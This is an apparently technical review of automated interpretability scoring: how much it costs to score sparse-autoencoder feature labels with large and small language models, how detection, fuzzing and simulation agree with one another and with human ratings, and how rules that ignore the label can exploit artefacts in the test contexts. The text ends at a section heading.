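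A group that needs only the average can stop after the first row. For full rankings, falling scorer prices have weakened the case for an embedding screen. With GPT-6 Luna, detection on 20 contexts costs about $360 per million features, less than the $520 for embeddings at the price Paulo and colleagues used (calculated). The screen still saves money if the group runs a small embedding model on its own hardware. Paulo and colleagues' embedding model had 400 million parameters, so if cost is proportional to size, embedding a million features would cost less than $10 (calculated from the Llama price).

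## Can a small or open model do the scoring?

The low cost estimates assume that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, is a good enough scorer. It probably is for detection and fuzzing, since its scores are close to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simulation is harder, and small models do it poorly from a prompt alone. But the research lab Transluce trained an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate, and simulation with that model costs less than detection with Llama 70B.

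### Prompted models of three sizes

Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three scorers. The table shows the median scores, with interquartile ranges in brackets. For comparison, random labels have medians close to chance.

| Method | Random labels | Scorer: Llama 3.1 8B | Scorer: Llama 3.1 70B | Scorer: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.51 | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.81) | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.86) | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.88) |
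| Detection | 0.51 | 0.70 (0.59 to 0.81) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | 0.72 (0.58 to 0.87) |
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.26 (0.25 to 0.31) | 0.29 (0.28 to 0.32) | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.36) |

Claude costs about nine times as much as Llama 70B for detection and fuzzing, yet their median scores differ by at most 0.02. Claude's detection scores vary more between features, with an interquartile range of 0.29 compared with 0.22 for Llama 70B. Claude may separate good labels from bad ones more sharply, or it may just apply narrow labels more strictly, and the medians and ranges alone aren't enough to tell which.

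Llama 8B scores 0.06 lower than Llama 70B on fuzzing and 0.04 lower on detection. It keeps 77 per cent of the larger model's margin over chance on fuzzing and 83 per cent on detection (calculated). These figures may not be reliable, because a separate table in the same paper, which compares *explainers* of different sizes, has the same fuzzing and detection figures for Llama 8B, including the quartiles. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree on all six numbers, so either one row is a copying error or both come from a run in which the 8B model wrote the labels and also scored them. In the second case, the drop would overstate the effect of a small scorer.

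In EleutherAI's 2024 experiments, weaker scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores to the same labels, but the scores of different models correlated, and Llama and Claude gave similar results on detection. Fuzzing with Llama 3 70B as the scorer failed almost completely on contexts with the wrong tokens marked, and the team suspected that the task was too hard. A model of that size may therefore be adequate for easy negative examples but fail on difficult ones.

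Llama 3.1 70B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, is also the default explainer in EleutherAI's *Delphi* library, according to the documentation. The library's sample code passes one model to both the explainer and the scorer. The compressed weights take up about 35 gigabytes instead of 140 (calculated), so they fit on a single 48-gigabyte card. Paulo and colleagues used a 4-bit version too, so the scores in the table already include any loss from compression.

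### The price of a better simulator

Claude's simulation scores are higher than Llama 70B's, and they correlate more strongly with scores from the other methods. On a set of 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores was 0.69 with Llama as the simulator and 0.75 with Claude. For simulation and detection scores, it was 0.31 with Llama and 0.38 with Claude.

Some of this difference could come from the procedure, because Claude had to simulate token by token, whereas Llama could have made all its predictions in a single pass.

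The savings from using Llama for detection and fuzzing depend heavily on which simulator is good enough (ratios calculated from the 2024 prices reported by Paulo and colleagues).

| Simulation set-up | Cost per 100,000 features | Multiple of detection with Llama 70B | Multiple of fuzzing with Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, token by token | $219,100 | 373 | 324 |
| Llama 70B, token by token | $18,700 | 32 | 28 |
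| Llama 70B, all at once | $3,600 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Detection and fuzzing are more than 300 times cheaper than simulation if simulation requires Claude, but only five or six times cheaper if a group can run simulation with Llama 70B and read its log-probabilities. Across 800 features, simulation scores from Llama had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, so they clearly carry information about the labels. Paying 61 times as much (calculated) for Claude would be hard to justify unless a study needed the most accurate token-level predictions available.

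### Training a small model to simulate

Transluce found a cheaper way to get good simulations. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the lab labelled all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron can have strongly positive or negative activations, so it needed a separate label for each. An explainer wrote 25 candidates for every label and a simulator picked the best, which meant scoring nearly 23 million candidates.

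All-at-once simulation with a prompted model was too slow for this, even though it needs only one pass per excerpt. The model had to be large to do the task from a prompt alone, and the prompt was long because each token needed a tab and a placeholder for its activation.

Transluce instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict an activation level from 0 to 10 directly at each token. The trained simulator receives only the label and the plain text, without instructions, worked examples or placeholders.

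A simulator should learn from accurate labels, but writing thousands of them by hand would have been expensive. Transluce therefore trained it in two stages:

1. For 2,109 neurons, the lab paired each excerpt with one of the explainer's candidates at random, whether good or bad. It trained a first simulator on these pairs for 1,500 steps of 64 excerpts.
2. The first simulator ranked the candidates for another 2,000 neurons. The lab then trained a second simulator on the best candidate for each direction, for 650 steps of 32 excerpts.

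The two stages used about 117,000 training examples. The final scoring run covered about 573 million excerpts (25 for each of the 23 million candidates), so training added almost nothing to the compute (calculated).

Scoring took 2,891 hours of GPU time on NVIDIA A100 cards and cost $5,174. Writing the candidates with a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini cost $15,951. The cost per candidate follows from these figures (calculated):

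| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 458,752 neurons × 2 directions × 25 | 22.9 million |
| Scoring one candidate | $5,174 ÷ 22.9 million | 0.023 cents |
| Writing one candidate | $15,951 ÷ 22.9 million | 0.070 cents |
| GPU rent | $5,174 ÷ 2,891 hours | $1.79 an hour |

This assumes that the bills cover both directions and all 25 candidates. The other published figures fit that assumption. Choi and colleagues estimate that scoring only the best label for every neuron would take 116 GPU hours, and 25 times that is 2,900 GPU hours. The explainer's output also works out to 26 tokens per candidate, a normal length for a label.

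Writing the labels therefore cost three times as much as scoring them, whereas in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, scoring a label costs many times more than writing it.

A fair cost comparison between the simulator and detection has to use the same amount of text for both. The simulator was run on 25 excerpts of up to 95 tokens for each candidate, 20 with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If the label and headings added about 35 tokens per excerpt, it processed roughly 3,250 tokens per candidate, at $0.07 per million tokens. Running the simulator on 100 contexts of 32 tokens would then take 6,700 tokens per feature and cost about $47 per 100,000 features.

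The trained simulator is 77 times cheaper than all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B. The shorter prompt accounts for a factor of about 16, and the lower price per token accounts for the remaining factor of five. The trained simulator is also 12 times cheaper than detection with Llama 70B, and slightly cheaper than the estimated $67 for detection with an 8-billion-parameter scorer. All of these figures are calculated. Once a group has such a simulator, cost is no longer a reason to prefer detection.

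The simulator responds to the label's content. One neuron fires on fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". Its five candidate labels scored from 0.01 for a vague one about technical information to 0.86 for one that listed the fragments.

Choi and colleagues also compared the pipeline's labels with those of a human expert on 100 neurons. The trained simulator gave the pipeline's labels an average score of 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. A prompted Llama 3.1 70B gave them 0.38 and 0.34 respectively. Both models scored the pipeline's labels higher on most neurons (75 for the trained simulator and 65 for the prompted model).

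The small model was trained on neurons from the same subject model, with labels in the same style, so it should do well on others of the same kind. Its higher scores therefore don't prove that it interprets labels better. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can learn uninterpretable patterns linking labels to activations, and could then give higher scores to labels that people find less useful. Picking the highest-scoring of 25 candidates would favour those labels. One remedy they suggest is to train the simulator on the activations that a human would predict from each label.

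A trained scorer can depend surprisingly little on the label. In Chen's experiments, a small model trained without any labels on one public set of snippets still reached 83 per cent of the score it reached when trained with them. A group that trains a simulator should therefore test it with shuffled labels, and use a different scorer for at least a sample of its published scores.

Transluce's simulator uses the same tokenizer as the model under study, so its predictions line up with the true activations. A model with a different tokenizer would need a new simulator or a way to match the tokens. Choi and colleagues say their method also applies to sparse autoencoder features, but they tested it on neurons.

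### Small scorers and GPT-4 on the same neurons

Chen compared several simulators on 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, using the labels and text that OpenAI published in 2023 along with GPT-4's predictions. The table shows the mean correlation between predicted and true activations.

| Scorer | Procedure | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | One question per token | 0.197 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's published predictions | 0.160 |
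| Llama 3.1 8B | All at once | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B | One question per token | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One question per token | 0.068 |
| Laya, 322 million parameters | One question per token | 0.012 |
| Laya, 421 million parameters | One question per token | 0.000 |

Jev, the commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. Shuffling the labels lowered its mean correlation to 0.017, so its predictions depend on the label. Jev could read the whole passage, while GPT-4 saw only the text up to each token, but when Chen hid the later text from Jev on 100 neurons, its score fell by only 0.002.

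Jev leads GPT-4 in ordinary correlation but not in rank correlation, where Jev scored 0.074 and GPT-4 scored 0.083. Ordinary correlation gives most weight to the few tokens with large activations, while rank correlation counts every token equally, including the many with activations near zero. About three quarters of Jev's lead in ordinary correlation came from predicting which passages had higher activations overall, and a quarter from locating the active tokens within a passage. With a four-level rating scale instead of a ten-level one, GPT-4 was slightly but significantly better in rank correlation. Jev is therefore roughly level with GPT-4 on this task, and better only in ordinary correlation, which is the measure most papers report.

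The comparison is weak evidence about current large models, because GPT-4's predictions date from 2023 and Chen tested no newer closed language model as a simulator. The makers of Jev have not disclosed its size or its training data, which could include OpenAI's public release. To reduce the risk that Jev had already seen the test data, Chen also tested it on newly computed activations for 49 features of GPT-2 small. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while Llama 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019.

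The open 8-billion-parameter model reached about 60 per cent of Jev's correlation on both data sets. On the neurons, its correlation was lower than GPT-4's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two Laya models, which are open and of the same type as Jev, did no better with real labels than with shuffled ones. They are much smaller than the 8B models, but they also differ in design and training, so this result doesn't establish a minimum size for a simulator.

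The procedure mattered as much as the model. On the passages that both runs completed, Llama 8B scored 0.057 lower with one question per token than with the all-at-once prompt. The all-at-once prompt included three worked examples, which may have helped. Jev's high score must therefore come from something other than its question format.

Jev also works for detection, which costs only $58 per 100,000 features. On 50 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.80 with real labels and 0.50 with shuffled ones. Its fuzzing accuracy was also 0.80, against 0.79 for Llama 70B on the same contexts. However, Chen shows that those contexts contain clues revealing the answer without the label.

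For simulation, a two-level rating scale costs less than half as much as the ten-level one and keeps about half of Jev's lead over GPT-4 (calculated).

A small open model isn't always cheap to run. Chen's all-at-once run with Llama 8B kept the GPU busy only 4.6 per cent of the time, because the server spent most of the time processing log-probabilities on the CPU. The run covered 11,590 passages in 2 hours and 10 minutes. At that speed, scoring 100 contexts for each of 100,000 features would take about 1,900 hours. At Transluce's rental price for an A100, that would cost $3,300, nearly as much as the estimate for Llama 70B (calculated). Chen used an H200, which is newer and more expensive.

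Most of the slowdown came from requesting the 100 most likely next tokens at each position. Chen's software did this because requesting only 20 had failed on 21 of 100 trial passages, each of which had at least one position where none of the numbers from 0 to 10 was among the 20. Reading the model's scores for those eleven numbers directly would avoid these failures and most of the slowdown.

### Newer open models

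Published comparisons of scorer size for detection still use Llama models from 2024. Other papers have used newer and smaller open models as scorers, but most didn't also score the same labels with a large model.

Getting answers in the right format can be a practical problem. When Chen ran Gemma 3 27B as a fuzzing scorer, 25 per cent of its answers failed to parse. Most of these were malformed lists with stray text or doubled commas, and others never closed the list or had the wrong number of entries. The failures left Gemma with usable scores for only 386 of 500 features. Llama 3.1 70B failed on only 16 of 8,102 prompts.

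A 25 per cent failure rate also raises the cost. If failures are independent and the software retries each failed prompt until it succeeds, it needs a third more prompts (calculated). Forcing the output into a fixed format, as EleutherAI did for simulation, should prevent most of these errors.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares small and large models as judges of written descriptions of a model's activations, a task related to scoring feature labels. Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial GPT-4.1 mini agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.88 between each pair. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.8-27B were less consistent, even though Qwen3.8-27B is newer than Qwen3-32B. The paper therefore uses Qwen3-32B as its main judge, which is less than half the size of Llama 3.3 70B.

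These results make a current open model of around 30 billion parameters a reasonable candidate for detection. A group could check such a model on its own features for little money. Scoring 300 features by detection costs less than $2 with Llama 70B at the 2024 price, and about $16 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (calculated).

### Comparing scores from different scorers

A small model's lower scores do no harm if the same model scores every feature in a study, but they can mislead researchers who compare scores across studies. In Paulo and colleagues' results, replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B as the scorer lowers the median detection score by 0.04, which is also the difference between their dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 features. A reader who missed the change of scorer could easily mistake its effect for a difference between dictionaries.

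Scores can differ substantially even when the same model does the scoring. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels and scores, stores fuzzing results for GPT-2 features from two scorers. On 500 features, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.812. When Chen ran the same Llama weights locally on the same contexts, the score was 0.861. This change was nearly as large as the gap between the two models, and different software and random sampling may both have contributed to it.

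Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, so nobody can score a new dictionary with it and compare the result with the stored scores. A group that uses an open model can keep the weights and avoid this problem, as long as it also records the compression, the software and the sampling settings.

EleutherAI suggests a calibration curve to convert the scores of one scorer into those of another. The simplest version stretches the margin over chance. If the medians of Paulo and colleagues are right, the conversion for detection from Llama 8B to Llama 70B is:

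**estimated 70B score = 0.5 + 1.2 × (8B score − 0.5)**

A score of 0.60 becomes 0.62, and the 8B median of 0.70 becomes 0.74. But 0.95 becomes 1.04, which is above the maximum of 1, so a usable calibration has to flatten near the top. It should be fitted to a few hundred features that both scorers have tested, with both good and bad labels. It may also need refitting for a new dictionary, because a small model could have more trouble with some kinds of features, such as those that depend on specialist knowledge.

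Calibration can correct the level but not the order of the features. If two scorers' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation r, the probability that they put two randomly chosen features in the same order is:

**share of pairs in the same order = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π**

The judges in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* had a rank correlation of 0.88, which means they would put about 85 per cent of pairs of items in the same order. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the judgements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, for 250 features. The rank correlation was 0.81 for labels of a feature's output and 0.65 for explanations of how its input and output are related, so the two models would order about 81 and 73 per cent of pairs alike (calculated). Two strong models can therefore often disagree about individual features, especially when the question calls for a broad judgement.

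Averages are more stable. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), which is not about interpretability, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 2,070 runs of AI agents. When scores were averaged over the runs of each agent set-up, the two judges' averages had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 on the three measures. Their absolute scores still differed, so the paper concludes that the choice of judge affects absolute scores more than rankings.

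The same should hold for averages over features if the scorer's errors affect all dictionaries equally. When the gap between two dictionaries is small, scoring a sample from both with a second model would test this directly.

### When one model writes and scores the labels

Many pipelines use the same model as explainer and scorer, which might give its own labels an unfair advantage. Language models do sometimes favour their own work. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, measures this with a formula that removes both the judge's general strictness and the real quality of the work. For label scoring, the same formula would be:

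**self-preference of A = (s_AA − s_AB) − (s_BA − s_BB)**

Here s_AB is the average score that model A gives to labels by model B. In *K-Bench*, where the judges rate the overall quality of answers, Grok 4.5's self-preference was 0.11 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same company, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

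Detection and fuzzing are less open to self-preference because the feature's activations determine the correct answers. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used only Llama to score labels that Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote for 16,384 features. They acknowledge that Llama may favour its own labels, but expect the classification tasks to reduce this bias for the same reason.

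The argument is sound for preferences about style, since a scorer's preference for a label's wording can't improve the label's accuracy. But a model may interpret its own labels more accurately than other models or people do. If an explainer uses a vague phrase in a particular way, the same model may interpret the phrase that way when it scores, and the label would get a high score even though a human reader would misunderstand it.

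The results of Paulo and colleagues suggest that a scorer favors its own labels only slightly, if at all. With Llama 70B as the scorer, the median detection score was 0.74 for Llama's own labels, 0.75 for Claude's and 0.74 for a human's. On fuzzing, Llama's labels scored 0.76 and the others 0.75. But if Claude's labels were better by a few hundredths, a self-preference of the same size would hide the difference, and we couldn't detect this using only one scorer.

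The study by Van der Ben and colleagues has the same limitation. They compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini as explainers and used Gemini Flash to score both. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases for their test of whether rewording a label changes its score. They acknowledge that this could make scores look more stable than they are, and suggest using a different model to write the paraphrases.

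Two models can avoid self-scoring if each scores only the labels that the other wrote, which is a good design for comparing dictionaries. But measuring self-preference requires all four combinations of explainer and scorer. In an invented example, model A gives its own labels 0.76 and model B's 0.74, while B gives A's labels 0.73 and its own 0.75. A's labels score 0.02 higher than B's when A is the scorer and 0.02 lower when B is, so the self-preference is 0.02 − (−0.02), or 0.04.

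With only two models, swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so the 0.04 could come entirely from A, entirely from B or from both. A third scorer that wrote none of the labels can separate these cases, because each model's preference then shows up as a difference from the third scorer's results. Testing both sets of labels with three scorers on 1,000 features takes 6,000 detection tests, which would cost about $35 at the 2024 price for Llama 70B (calculated).

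## Do the cheaper scores measure the same thing as the dearer ones?

Fuzzing ranks labels in much the same order as simulation. Detection agrees with simulation less, and the two cheapest scores barely agree with it. But simulation doesn't seem to be the right standard for judging the other scores, because it matches human ratings no better than detection does. How researchers build the test contexts may matter more than which scoring method they choose. On several public test sets, a simple rule that doesn't use the label outperforms the language model.

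### Agreement on 800 labels

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels with five methods. The features came from four layers of the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer for every method except embedding scoring. The third column of the table is calculated on the assumption that the scores follow bell curves. Two unrelated scores would agree on 50 per cent of pairs.

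| Method | Rank correlation with simulation | Pairs of labels in the same order as simulation | Rank correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 78% | 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 65% | – |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 59% | 0.71 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 55% | 0.62 |

Simulation and fuzzing test whether a label identifies the right tokens, while the other three methods test whether it identifies the right passages. Surprisal scores correlate at 0.79 with embedding scores, so noise alone doesn't explain the low figure for surprisal.

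Simulator errors explain only a little of the disagreement. Simulation with Claude agreed slightly better with the other scores, but its correlation with surprisal was only 0.10.

### Why fuzzing follows simulation

Simulation and fuzzing give similar results because features are sparse. A feature is typically active on a few tokens and zero on the rest, so the correlation depends mainly on finding the active ones. Suppose a feature has activations of 5 and 9 on two tokens of a 32-token context and zero on the other 30. A scorer that predicts 1 for those two tokens and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.96, even though it misses the difference between 5 and 9. If it predicts 1 for two of the inactive tokens instead, the correlation is −0.06.

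A simulator has to find the active tokens, whereas in fuzzing the software has already marked some. One feature's label in the study, which begins "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The simulator has to predict which parts of the URL activate the feature, and the label gives little indication of which ones do. If a URL takes up 12 tokens of a 32-token context, only one of them is active, and the simulator gives all 12 the same number, the correlation is 0.23 (calculated). In fuzzing, the marked tokens either belong to a link or, most likely, have nothing to do with one, so the scorer only has to recognise links.

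Both scores are informative here because the label is good enough for finding URLs but too vague for finding the active token. Fuzzing could also have exposed the vagueness if some of its incorrect examples had marked the wrong part of a URL.

A label can also do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Another feature's label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. When the software marks "is" or "is needed", the scorer correctly accepts the example, and the fuzzing score is 0.9. Detection has no marks, so the scorer has to judge the whole passage, and verbs like these appear in almost every passage. The detection score is 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

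Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. Fuzzing and detection together cost about a third as much as all-at-once simulation (calculated from their Llama prices). Van der Ben and colleagues also advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because they found it unreliable in all their comparisons.

### Which scores match human ratings?

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted particular contexts, 700 in total. The raters chose from four options, ranging from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". Each label's rating is an average over at least five contexts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the sample size. The costs are the published estimates for Llama, with simulation done all at once.

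| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Approximate 95% interval | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 | $3,600 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 | – |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 | $50 |

With 81 labels, we can tell the top three scores from the bottom two, but we can't rank the top three. We calculate that even if fuzzing and simulation matched people equally well, a gap as large as the one between them would appear about one time in eight. We also calculate that a study would need roughly 250 labels to have a good chance of confirming a difference this large.

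The comparison counts against treating simulation as the standard, because simulation has no visible advantage over a method that costs a sixth as much, though this doesn't prove that fuzzing is better. EleutherAI had already written in 2024 that it did not view simulation as a "ground-truth" score. Some researchers still justify fuzzing by its correlation with simulation, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) do in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, where they report mainly fuzzing scores. Fuzzing's correlation with human ratings would have been a better reason for that choice.

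The rating task may have favoured fuzzing, though. The top option refers to the activation of the tokens, so the raters apparently saw which tokens were active, much as a fuzzing scorer sees marked tokens. If they saw only active contexts, they would have had no reason to mark down an overly broad label, because it would have fitted every context.

Paulo and Belrose provide a second human comparison from their label-free test of 56 features, which they also took themselves. Their accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (calculated), but these contexts also had marked tokens, which again makes the task resemble fuzzing. The study didn't include simulation. On a set of 40 features, two people's results correlated at 0.87, so automatic scores still have room to improve.

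To save money, researchers usually test simulation on a mixture of a feature's strongest contexts and some random ones. EleutherAI points out that an overly broad label can then score well. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a simulator could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 evaluation measures for this kind of fault. They took a record of which inputs contain a concept and either deleted half the correct entries or added false ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Correlation passed both tests, but not when they calculated it on the usual mixture of the most strongly activating inputs and random ones. AUROC, which many detection and fuzzing studies report, also failed.

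A good score also doesn't show that the subject model learned the feature in training. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and in many settings the fuzzing scores came close to those for trained models. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which are easy to describe. The labels for these features may be perfectly accurate, so a more expensive scorer would not solve this problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder itself random, and the interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training.

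### Scores earned without the label

Chen tested how well a rule could score using only the way the software had built the test, without the label or the text. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia, on 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. A run typically has 20 active contexts of 17 tokens and five inactive ones.

The software marks active and inactive contexts differently. In an active context, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the strongest one there. In an inactive context, it marks tokens in pseudo-random positions, and the number of marks is the average number of active tokens in the run's active contexts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which go unmarked in the active contexts. For example, if every active context has activations of 10, 2 and 1, each active context gets one mark and each inactive context gets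 three. Across the GPT-2 runs, inactive contexts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

A rule can therefore reject every context with exactly n marks and accept the rest. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which were almost always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. In one run, every inactive context had two marks and every active context had one, so counting the marks gave the correct answer in all 25 cases.

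This rule requires n, which the scorer isn't given. Chen also tried a rule that uses only one context at a time and accepts it if the marks form a single unbroken stretch. On 500 new features, this rule reached 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of Gemma runs, it did slightly worse than the language models.

Neuronpedia stored the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks by rerunning the scoring software. The software reproduced the stored order of the contexts in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the reconstructed marks are right.

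The table compares language models with rules that ignore the label, both on the same kind of test. Fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and simulation scores are correlations.

| Test contexts | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 | Reject contexts with n marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 | Accept if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
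| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Reject contexts with n marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing built to current Delphi rules | Reject if the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI's neurons, simulation | Predict activity in the first five contexts | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

The middle-token rule works because the software centres each active context on its strongest token and uses the same random seed for every inactive context, so the marks in inactive contexts fall in the same places. Delphi no longer centres contexts by default, but it always marks the 25th token of a 32-token inactive context and marks that token in only 4.3 per cent of active contexts.

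Detection avoids these clues because its contexts have no marks. *SAEBench*, for example, centres its contexts on the strongest token but shows them unmarked, so none of the mark rules can work. The text could still contain other clues, which Chen's rules don't cover.

Simulation has no marks either, but the position of the strongest token can reveal the answer. In Neuronpedia's GPT-2 data, the middle token has the highest activation in 91 per cent of active contexts. On 49 features, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gave a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the commercial model Jev.

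OpenAI's data from 2023 have a different clue, since each neuron's five strongest contexts come first in the file. GPT-4 never saw this order and couldn't have used it. The result in the table shows how much correlation a scorer can earn by separating strong contexts from weak ones, without finding a single active token. Chen splits the correlation into a part within contexts and a part between them:

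**r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂**

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each context's average, and r_b is the correlation between the averages. η² is the share of the true variation that lies between contexts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a prediction is constant within every context, η̂ is 1 and the first term disappears, so the score can't exceed η. In OpenAI's data η averages 0.288, so a scorer given only the average activation of each context could score higher than GPT-4's 0.160.

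### Do the language models use these clues?

A language model may not use a clue that the test contains. To check this for fuzzing, Chen gave each inactive context the marks of an active context of the same length. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score of 0.861 fell by only 0.001, and Gemma 3 27B's rose by 0.028. Neither model's score seems to have depended on the marks.

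In Paulo and colleagues' study, random labels had fuzzing scores near chance. This also suggests that the scorer did not rely on the marks, since a scorer that did would do well whatever the label.

The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is less reassuring. The model accepted active contexts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Llama's acceptance rate fell by only about 4 points on the same contexts, which suggests that their difficulty is not the whole explanation. Chen couldn't repeat the test with matched marks because Google had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash.

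Chen concludes that we can learn little about a label from the level of its score on these data. This seems too strong for Llama, which still scored 0.86 when the marks no longer gave any clues, though the original contexts couldn't have shown that it was using the label. The risk that scores don't depend on the label is greater for a scorer trained on such contexts, like the small model that kept 83 per cent of its score without any labels.

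Chen also doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's centred contexts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on new contexts cut at random positions. A test planned in advance found no sign that centring had distorted the ranking. But the same test also found nothing when Chen planted a clue. The clue raised the scores without changing their order much, so nobody knows how well the test would detect a real distortion. In fuzzing with Llama, matching the marks changed the gap between the 16,000-feature and 131,000-feature Gemma dictionaries by 0.004.

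### Better contexts or a better scorer?

For fuzzing, better test contexts are probably worth more than a pricier scorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about nine times as much as Llama for fuzzing but gives the same median score. The difference would pay for eight more rounds of fuzzing with Llama, each on 100 contexts (calculated).

Those rounds could include harder incorrect examples, such as a URL with the wrong part marked. For detection, Paulo and colleagues suggest finding inactive contexts through features whose directions are similar to that of the feature being tested. Random inactive contexts rarely contain the token that a feature responds to, so they can't show whether the feature fires on that token everywhere or only in certain contexts. Many current labels reportedly don't distinguish a feature from similar features, and random contexts would not reveal this.

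Simple design choices, such as context length, can also shift scores as much as a change of scorer. Jev's simulation scores were 0.084 higher on 17-token contexts than on 64-token ones. In Paulo and colleagues' study, the median simulation score was 0.04 higher with Claude than with Llama. These differences come from different features and models, so they are only roughly comparable.

But harder contexts could make a stronger scorer more useful, since Llama 3 70B already struggled with wrongly marked examples in EleutherAI's early experiments. A group could test this by running two scorers on a few hundred features with both easy and hard contexts. None of these studies directly compares the two ways of spending the money.

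### Publishing a label-free score

Chen proposes that researchers publish every score beside the score of the best rule that doesn't use the label, tested on the same contexts. Under this proposal, a score counts as evidence about the label only if it beats the rule's score and the scorer doesn't beat the rule when the labels are shuffled. For Neuronpedia's GPT-2 fuzzing runs, the scorer's result would be 0.838 and the rule's 0.979. For Llama with matched marks, they would be 0.860 and about 0.50.

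For fuzzing, researchers can calculate the best possible score from the number of marks alone:

**best balanced accuracy = ½ + ¼ × Σ_k |p_active(k) − p_inactive(k)|**

Here p_active(k) and p_inactive(k) are the shares of active and inactive contexts with k marks. Suppose 90 per cent of active contexts have one mark and 10 per cent have two, while all inactive contexts have two. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9, so counting marks gives a balanced accuracy of 0.95. If both kinds of context have the same distribution of marks, the sum is zero and the best possible score is 0.5.

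These checks cost almost nothing, because they use marks and activations the software already has and need no language model. Matching the marks doesn't add contexts either. Testing shuffled labels does require another scoring run, but fuzzing 1,000 features with Llama costs about $7 (calculated). Groups should also store the marks with the scores, so that others can check them without reconstructing the test.

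For simulation, Chen recommends cutting contexts at random positions and reporting the within-context part of the correlation. Each context should also begin with the special token that normally opens a text. When Chen recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's contexts, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with this token and 0.08 without it.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that covers the corpus, the choice of active contexts, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. It has no entry for the scorer or for how the software builds inactive contexts. Their stability check would also miss the clues Chen found, because a clue present in every run doesn't make the scores vary.

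## Which scores do large dictionary releases report, and is cost the reason?

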